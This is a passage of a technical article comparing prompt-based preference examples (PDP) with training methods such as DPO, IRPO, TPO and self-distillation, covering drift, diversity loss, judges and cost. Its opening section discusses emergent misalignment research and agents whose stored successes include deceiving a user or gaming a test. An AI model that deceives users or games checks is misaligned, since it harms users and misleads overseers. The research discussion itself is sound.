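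Bad examples on one subject can also affect a model's behavior on others, although the clearest evidence comes from training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how training a model on bad code or bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. A small number of correct examples reversed this. One proposed explanation is that the model infers from the bad examples what kind of author to imitate, and then imitates that author on every subject.

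*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that exists before the extra training. Suppressing the pattern during training reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases. If the capacity for misbehaviour is already there, a prompt might activate it without training, but these experiments don't establish that.

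PDP's examples seem unlikely to do so, because the effect in that research depended on apparent intent, and an honest mistake about flight dates doesn't suggest a malicious author. The concern is more relevant to agents whose stored successes include deceiving a user or gaming a test, because a program that checks only the outcome would label those attempts as good.

### Warning signs

Average accuracy is a poor early warning because it can hold steady while a model's attempts become more alike. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, is 99.6%. Later, it always solves five of the problems and never solves the other five. Its average accuracy is still 50%, but its pass@8 has also fallen to 50%, and more sampling won't produce a good trace for the five it never solves.

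This limits what later rounds can achieve. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), two small Qwen models repeatedly combined their own answers to maths problems. Their average accuracy rose but never exceeded the first round's pass@4. Making the first answers more varied barely changed their average accuracy but improved the final result. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) argues that variety shrinks well before the usual quality measures fall. That paper studies training loops, so it applies to prompts only by analogy. Checking for a loss of variety would take little extra compute, because PDP already samples dozens of traces per question.

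A shrinking gap between the best and worst traces is a warning sign specific to PDP. If checked scores are rising at the same time, the model may have mastered the example questions, and harder ones would help. If checked scores aren't rising, the traces have probably become more alike without becoming better.

The other sign to watch for is the model's scores diverging from checked scores. Anyone who read only the judge's scores would have thought Pan and colleagues' essays were steadily improving. Someone running a self-judged loop should therefore plot both sets of scores after every refresh, and stop if the model's scores rise while the checked scores stay flat.

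Detecting drift requires a set of checked questions that are never used as examples. The set needs to be large because early drift is small. In the odds model, three refreshes raise the error rate from about 6% to 12%. Among 100 independent answers, that means about 12 errors instead of 6, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 800 answers, the rise would be about four standard errors. Trip planning has enough questions for this, but AIME doesn't.

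A checked set also becomes less reliable with repeated testing. If each useless refresh has a 5% chance of looking like a clear improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will. It makes sense to keep a second set that is used only occasionally, and never to decide which prompts to accept.

### Breaking the loop

The most reliable remedy is to generate new traces with the ordinary prompt, without any pairs. Errors in the old pairs then can't carry over to the new ones. The model can still make its usual mistakes, but they don't build up from round to round. For trip planning, this means generating 320 traces again, which is a modest amount of work for something done rarely. The drawback is that the new pairs can't build on any improvement from the old ones. That seems a small loss, since nobody has shown that a second round of PDP adds anything.

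Mixing in traces from the ordinary prompt is a reasonable compromise. In the odds model with k at 1.30, if half of every new pool comes from the ordinary prompt, where the error affects 5.8% of traces, the error settles at about 8% instead of growing indefinitely. If only a quarter does, it settles at about 19%. Keeping some original traces in the pool should help for the same reason.

Deletion rules can remove harmful examples from memory. Xiong and colleagues deleted a stored example once the agent had retrieved it several times and performed badly on average when using it. When an outside check judged performance, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged it, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, so a poor judge makes deletion harmful. Removing rarely used examples, regardless of quality,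 was safer. On hospital records with the outside check, this rule shrank the memory from 1,012 examples to 302 with no loss of accuracy.

When no outside check exists, using a different model as the judge gives partial protection. In Buvanesh and colleagues' programming tests, Google's Gemma model correctly ranked about a third of the pairs that Qwen3.5-4B got wrong. Keeping only the pairs on which the two models agreed would cut the share misranked from 23% to about 18%. A stronger judge helps more. Choosing among Qwen's solutions using GPT-OSS-20B's ratings instead of Qwen's own raised accuracy from 57.0% to 71.6%.

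A version history makes the other remedies easier. Each saved prompt should come with its checked scores, and each trace with a record of the prompt the model was using. If a pair later turns out to be wrong, a program can then find every trace the pair might have influenced, much as Wang, Panaganti and Zhou traced their rules. Without that record, the only safe course is to discard everything made since the error entered, which may be hard to do because the time of the error may be unknown.

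PDP has an advantage here because everything it has learned is in the prompt. A person can read the pairs, remove one to see what changes, or delete them all to restore the original model immediately. ReasoningBank's written lessons share this advantage, and because each is only a few sentences long, they are much easier to read than PDP's 27,000 tokens of unfinished maths and science work.

A reviewer who shares the model's assumption will miss it when reading. Resetting the prompt also doesn't correct outputs that have already been sent elsewhere. If traces written under a bad prompt remain in the pool for the next refresh, the error can return after the reset, so the pool must be restored to an earlier version too.

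## Comparison with training on the same preferences

Developers who have preference pairs usually train a model on them. Training adjusts the weights to make the preferred trace more likely relative to the rejected one. After training, the model needs neither trace in its context.

### What training does with a pair

Direct Preference Optimization, which dates from 2023, is the closest training method to PDP because it works directly on pairs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains that DPO takes the same data as earlier methods but skips the separate reward model. For one pair, *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives the loss as

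L = −log σ(β × [(s⁺ − s⁻) − (s⁺_ref − s⁻_ref)]).

- s⁺ and s⁻ are the log-probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and rejected traces. A trace's log-probability is the sum of the natural logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.
- s⁺_ref and s⁻_ref are the same quantities for the reference model, a frozen copy from before training.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The smaller it is, the further the model has to move from the reference to reach a given loss.
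- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose both traces are 100 tokens long. Before training, s⁺ is −120, a typical token probability of about 30%, and s⁻ is −115, so the model is more likely to write the worse trace. Because the model starts out identical to the reference, the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After some training, s⁺ has risen to −118 and s⁻ has fallen to −121, so the bracket is 2 + 6 = 8. With β at 0.1, σ(0.8) is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Further steps on this pair are also smaller, because step size is proportional to 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.31.

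The loss depends only on the gap between the traces, so it can stay the same even if the preferred trace becomes less likely. If s⁺ had fallen to −125 and s⁻ to −128, the bracket would still be 8 and the loss still 0.37, but the preferred trace would be about 150 times less likely than before. Some versions therefore add a second term that rewards the model for giving the preferred trace a high probability. With a weight of 0.5 on the average loss per token, the total loss is 0.96 in the first case and 1.00 in the second, so training favours the first.

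The choice of β matters in practice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with β at 0.05, but raised β to 0.2 in one setting after the model collapsed into counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) or repeating itself.

PDP's pairs would suit DPO in that their traces are meant to be equally long. A longer trace usually has a lower log-probability, so pairs of unequal length can teach a model about length instead of quality. But PDP's traces also stop mid-thought, so a developer would have to make sure the training data doesn't mark the cut as the end of the response, or the model might learn to stop there.

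A bigger obstacle is that PDP has very few pairs. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model trained with DPO on over 100,000 pairs. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports runs on sonnet writing with 65, 97 and 325 pairs. The two smaller sets improved a text-similarity score of about 42 by 0.3 points or less. The 325 pairs gave no improvement, perhaps because they came from only 65 prompts, so the model kept seeing the same ones. PDP would have the same problem, because the thousands of pairs it can yield at each checkpoint all come from the same 30 science questions.

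### Training on self-generated pairs

Several methods from 2024 have a model write its own training pairs. They differ mainly in how they decide which response is better:

- Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (IRPO) uses known answers. It pairs a trace that reached the right answer with one that didn't, trains on the pairs, and repeats with the new model.
- Self-Rewarding Language Models, after some initial training on human data, have the model score its own responses. The highest and lowest become a pair.
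- Self-Consistency Preference Optimization uses a vote, preferring the most common answer to a rare one.
- Self-Taught Evaluators train the judge instead of the writer. The model answers a slightly altered version of a question, and the method assumes that this answer is the worse reply to the original.

Only IRPO has an outside check on each answer. The other methods can reinforce a mistake that the model usually makes, for the same reasons that repeated prompting can. They can also run out of preference pairs to train on, once a model gives all its responses the top score or all its attempts agree.

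An outside check doesn't guarantee steady progress either. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, ran three rounds of IRPO on models from the Qwen2.5 family. On school maths, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 83.9% to 91.4% in the first round and then levelled off. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it rose from 62.5% to 64.3%, then fell to 63.2% and 60.6%, below where it started. Training on maths also lowered its score on medical questions, from 52.6% after one round to 41.3% after three. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, kept improving on MedQA.

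Zhong and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. Easy questions supply most of the correct traces, and many of those traces are repetitive. Even the 7-billion-parameter model failed all ten attempts at more than 500 training questions. Their method, HSIR, searches failed traces for a point where the model had already reached the right answer. It cuts the trace there and prompts the model for an answer, much as PDP does at its checkpoints. It also drops repetitive traces, detected from the model's internal activity. After three rounds of DPO, accuracy averaged 73.4% over three models and two tasks, compared with 68.0% for IRPO and 62.5% before the first round. Responses were also 42% shorter than before the first round, which is useful when tokens are limited.

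Cutting a trace where it first mentions the right answer can reward guessing on multiple-choice questions. In Zhong and colleagues' example, the trace goes back and forth between C and D, and the program cuts it at "perhaps the answer is D". D is correct, so the trace counts as a success. PDP's hydrogen example has the same weakness.

Two further tests show how much of the signal came from outside the model. Zhong and colleagues replaced the known answers with a majority vote and trained on the successful traces without pairs. One round still raised average accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 6.7 with known answers. This is encouraging for self-judgement, at least where the most common answer is usually right.

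The other test is less encouraging, because most of the apparent self-improvement depended on reasoning from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Before any self-training, the models learned to reason from 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces. The 3-billion-parameter model then improved from 49.0% to 55.7% on MedQA. When it wrote its own starting traces instead, with three of DeepSeek-R1's as examples, it improved only from 48.7% to 50.2%.

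### Training for good answers at every budget

The closest trained counterpart to PDP is AnytimeReasoner, the method that Qi and colleagues developed for models that someone may stop at any time. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard way to train reasoning models. GRPO samples several attempts at a question, scores them, and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. It normally scores only the finished attempt. AnytimeReasoner scores it at several points:

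1. The model writes eight traces for a maths problem, each up to 8,000 tokens long.
2. A program cuts each trace at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The model writes four answers from each cut trace.
3. A rule-based checker compares the answers with the known one, and the share that are right becomes the score at that budget.
4. Training rewards each part of a trace for the scores at the budgets that follow it, after subtracting an estimate of what those scores would have been anyway.

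With equal weight on all four budgets, a trace that supports the right answer from 2,000 tokens onwards earns a total of 1, while one that supports it only at 8,000 tokens earns 0.25. Ordinary GRPO would give both traces the full reward. The subtraction in the last step uses the trace's earlier scores and the average of the other traces, so if the answer was already right at 4,000 tokens, the text after that point gets little credit.

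Qi and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,315 problems. The table gives average results on five maths benchmarks. "Anytime accuracy" is the average accuracy over 32 budgets of up to 8,000 tokens. It does not use the running maximum that complicates PDP's index.

| Model | Anytime accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
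| AnytimeReasoner, rewarded only for the full trace | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, rewarded equally at all budgets | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The version in the third row was trained to write answers from cut traces and used a less noisy baseline, but it didn't reward reasoning for making progress early. Those two changes account for 1.9 of the 3.0 points by which the full method beat GRPO in anytime accuracy. A model may therefore do badly at small budgets partly because it is poor at answering from unfinished reasoning. PDP's prompt doesn't address this, because it shows cut traces without the answers that followed them.

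On AIME 2024, AnytimeReasoner raised anytime accuracy from 16.3% to 22.9%, whereas PDP's average gain in its index on the same contest was close to zero. Qi and colleagues measured their result more precisely, with 320 traces per problem. But their model was small and had plenty of room to improve, and its shortest training budget was longer than PDP's longest budget. They also needed over a thousand times as many checked questions as PDP.

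### Critiques for each query, against a trained model

*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to follow instructions but had no preference training, then used the same reward model in two ways.

For the trained version, the Llama model wrote five responses to each prompt in a public collection. The reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the Llama model on about 64,000 such pairs. For the untrained version, Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO), the model wrote five responses to the user's own question, read the best and worst, and explained why one was better. It turned this critique into suggestions and wrote five new responses. After two rounds of revision, a program returned the highest-scoring of the 15 responses.

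| Test | Before | With DPO | With TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 61.8 | 63.4 | 71.2 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 44.1 | 50.4 | 69.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 27.8 | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| XSTest (refusing only when appropriate) | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.4 |

TPO did better on all four, but it had a large advantage. It could use the reward model on the actual test question and choose among 15 responses, while the trained model wrote one. A fairer test would choose among 15 responses from the trained model in the same way. But TPO does more than choose among responses. On a sample of questions, GPT-4 preferred its results to the best of 60 ordinary responses 57.5% of the time.

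Li and colleagues also applied TPO to Meta's own preference-trained version of the model, which then scored 71.6 on MATH-500 and 69.5 on Arena-Hard. Those scores are almost identical to TPO's results on the version without preference training, so the earlier training added little on these tests once TPO was used.

When the model revised its best response without seeing a worse one, its reward scores rose less from the second round onwards. TPO therefore seems to benefit from the contrast. This bears on PDP's rejected traces, although in TPO both responses answer the question at hand and a written critique explains the difference. A Llama model with 8 billion weights got worse with each round, which suggests that smaller models can't always use such critiques.

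*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with compressed versions of the models. TPO again scored higher than DPO on MATH-500 (32.0 against 25.8), but slightly lower on a newer version of Arena-Hard (6.0 against 6.3). The starting model scored only 22.0 on MATH-500, compared with 61.8 in the original study. Compression alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of about 40 points, so the test may have differed in other ways too. TPO did better at maths in both studies, but its lead on difficult requests may not be reliable.

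### Written lessons instead of a training run

A team led by Tencent researchers went further and imitated a whole training run in text. Their *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps GRPO's groups of attempts but stores what they teach as a list of written lessons:

1. The model attempts each practice problem five times with the current lessons in its prompt.
2. A program scores the attempts against the known answer and skips any problem where all five did equally well.
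3. The model summarises each attempt, compares the summaries, and writes a short lesson about why some succeeded.
4. The model adds, deletes or rewrites entries in the list, and the next pass begins.

The team made three passes over 100 maths problems with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion weights and could run code while solving problems. They then tested it on two AIME contests, with 32 attempts per problem:

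| What the prompt contained | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| Lessons the model wrote without practising | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Lessons from single attempts | 80.4% | 69.3% |
| Lessons from groups, without known answers | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| Lessons from groups, with known answers | 82.7% | 73.3% |

The gains were 2.7 and 5.4 points with known answers but 0.7 and 1.0 without them. The smaller gains amount to less than one problem per contest and could easily be chance. Comparing attempts within a group also seems to matter, since lessons from single attempts helped much less. If these differences are real, PDP benefits both from contrasting attempts at the same question and from having something other than the model decide which attempt was right.

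The team's main claim is that this method beats training at a fraction of the cost. Making the lessons cost about $18, while the team estimates that training ReTool, a system that solves maths problems with code, costs about $10,000. ReTool scored 67.0% and 49.3% on the two contests, well below the last row of the table. But ReTool has only 32 billion weights, and DeepSeek's model was already 13 points ahead of it on AIME 2024 before the lessons, which added another 2.7 points.

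Results for models of similar size favour training by a wide margin:

| Model with about 32 billion weights | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before and after lessons | 29.1% → 33.5% | 19.5% → 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before and after ReTool training | 29.6% → 67.0% | 23.1% → 49.3% |

The models differ but started from similar scores. Training added 37.4 and 26.2 points, while lessons added 4.4 and 5.9. The team switched off Qwen3-32B's ability to reason at length before answering, so its low starting score doesn't reflect its full ability. The $18 result is best read as evidence that renting a much larger model can be better value than training a small one.

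Training lowered the success rate on a test of web searching from 31.9% for the original model to 18.3% for ReTool. Lessons avoid this side effect because a user can keep one list for maths and another for web searching, and load whichever suits the task.

### How many queries it takes for training to pay

Training has a high initial cost, while a long prompt adds a little to the cost of every query. Training becomes cheaper overall after

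N = (cost of training − cost of making the prompt) / (extra cost per query with the prompt).

By the Tencent team's figures, at October 2025 prices, training costs $10,000 and the trained model then costs $0.005 per problem. The lessons cost $18 and the larger model costs $0.02 per problem. Training therefore becomes cheaper overall after about 665,000 problems ($9,982 / $0.015).

With light use, the trained model may never recover its training cost. The $0.005 per problem assumes four rented GPUs that together cost $2 an hour and solve 400 problems in that time. If only 50 problems arrive each hour, each one costs $0.04, which is more than the larger model costs. At 100 problems an hour the two models cost the same per problem, so the trained model recovers its training cost only if it handles more than that.

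These figures also compare two models of very different size and accuracy. For PDP, it is more useful to ask when training a model would be cheaper than keeping the pairs in its prompt. The next table uses an illustrative price of $0.50 per million input tokens, a 90% discount for a stored prompt, and otherwise equal running costs. For scale, AnytimeReasoner's run used eight GPUs for about 30 hours, which would cost about $480 at $2 per GPU-hour.

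| PDP prompt | Extra cost per query | Queries to recover $500 | Queries to recover $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, not stored | $0.0036 | 139,000 | 2.8 million |
| Trips, stored | $0.00036 | 1.4 million | 28 million |
| Maths and science, not stored | $0.0135 | 37,000 | 741,000 |
| Maths and science, stored | $0.00135 | 370,000 | 7.4 million |

The break-even number is inversely proportional to the token price, so it is easy to recalculate when prices change, as they often do. If tokens cost half as much, training needs twice as many queries to recover its cost. Few private users will ask a model to plan 139,000 trips, but a travel company might do so in a month.

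Methods that use a lot of computation per query reach the break-even point with training after far fewer queries. Li and colleagues estimate that training their DPO model took 72,840 petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations) and that TPO takes about 9.3 per query. Training therefore uses less computation in total after about 7,800 queries, ignoring the comparatively small amount the trained model uses to answer them. Li and colleagues describe TPO's computation as negligible next to training, but this no longer holds for a service that handles thousands of queries.

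### Moving the gain from the prompt to the weights

A developer can use both methods. They can first test a prompt, which requires no training, and later train the model to behave as if the prompt were still there.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, did this with lessons that a model had written, without known answers, from its own solutions to maths problems. The model answers a new question without the lessons. A frozen copy with the lessons in its prompt then computes its own probability for every token in that answer. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's.

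Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% on the maths test at the start, 77.6% with the lessons in its prompt and 79.7% after training, without them. On a simple navigation game, a smaller model went from 6.3% to 20.2% with lessons and 26.5% after training. A separate measure of instruction-following hardly changed in the maths experiment. The trained model did better than the prompted model it was copying, possibly because it practised on about 6,400 questions during training. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of where the lessons are stored.

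This approach could suit PDP better than DPO does. Eight pairs are far too few for DPO but enough for one prompt, and the additional training questions don't need answers. The 27,000 tokens of maths and science examples would be needed only during training. But if a prompt doesn't help, there is little to train into the weights, so PDP's trip-planning prompt would be the natural one to try.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the informed copy of the model something more specific: feedback on the attempt it is reading, or a successful attempt at the same question. For each token, the training signal is

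log [P(token with feedback) / P(token without feedback)].

If the model gave a token a 20% chance before the feedback and 60% after it, the signal is log 3, or 1.1, and training makes that token more likely. If the chance fell from 40% to 10%, the signal is −1.4. In one example, the model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is to leave out n. The signal is close to zero for most of the program and large where the code sets the end of the range. DPO would instead raise or lower the probability of the whole program.

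On recent programming-contest problems, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with this method and to 41.2% with GRPO. On science and tool-use tasks where the only feedback was whether an answer was right or wrong, the method used successful attempts as the examples and averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Its responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

In one test, Hübotter and colleagues found evidence against showing a model its mistakes. They added the original failed attempt to the informed copy's prompt, next to a successful attempt and the error messages. The copy then reached the same result as the failed attempt 30% of the time, up from 10%, and the trained model's accuracy dropped from 48.3% to 44.5%. PDP's rejected traces come from other questions, which makes direct copying harder, but they could still make a model more likely to use the approach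 they show.

Self-teaching can also fail. When the informed copy changed freely along with the model, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a frozen copy and about 50% with one that changed slowly. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method did worse than GRPO, presumably because small models make less use of feedback in a prompt.

The text that the informed copy reads matters a good deal. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that a critique matched to the steps of the model's own solution worked 5.3 points better than a reference solution. A reference solution is worded differently throughout, so it pushes the model to change steps that were already correct. A PDP prompt might have a similar fault if its traces differ from the model's normal style, but PDP uses the model's own traces,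 which should help. The developers of the Index model found something similar when training it to refuse unsafe requests. Training on human-written refusals made the model refuse too much and forget other skills, while self-generated refusals avoided both problems.

### Choosing between them

| | Pairs in the prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | A few hundred traces to sample and score | GPU time, expertise and tests for side effects |
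| Cost per query | Thousands of extra input tokens | No extra tokens, but a private model may need its own GPUs |
| Checked questions | 5 to 30 for PDP | Usually thousands |
| Size of the gain | Large for some models on trips, small elsewhere | Often larger when the outside check is good |
| Permanence | Ends when the prompt does | Lasts, and can weaken other skills |
| Inspection and reversal | A person can read the pairs and delete any one of them | Old weights can be restored, but removing one pair's effect means training again |
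| Access | Any model that accepts a long prompt and shows its reasoning | The weights, or a provider that offers training |

Putting the preference pairs in the prompt is a better choice than training on them for someone with a handful of checkable examples, modest traffic or a model whose weights are private. It also suits tasks whose rules change. For example, if an airline drops a route, a travel firm can replace the affected pairs the same afternoon.

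Training is better when there are thousands of questions with reliable answers and enough queries to make it worthwhile. It also has an advantage when the model must respond within a few hundred tokens or run on a small device, because a trained model doesn't need a long prompt. The results at 32 billion weights suggest that a developer who needs a large improvement and can't switch to a stronger model will probably have to train.

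Self-generated preferences of unknown quality are probably safer in a prompt than in training, because any damage is easier to undo, but both uses still need an outside check.

No published study appears to put a set of preference pairs in a model's prompt and also train the same model on exactly those pairs. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) includes both approaches, but its prompts contain written descriptions of a person's preferences, while DPO trains on the pairs. Li and colleagues used the same model and reward model for both approaches, but their pairs came from different questions.

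Such a study would be fairly simple with an open model and the trip-planning task. Researchers could make pairs from 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 trips, using the same rule checker throughout. At each size, they would train one copy of the model with DPO and give another as many of the pairs as fit in its prompt. A third copy would learn from the prompt by distillation on unscored trips. Testing all three on the same new trips at every token budget would show how many pairs training needs to outperform prompting, which would probably do better at five trips.
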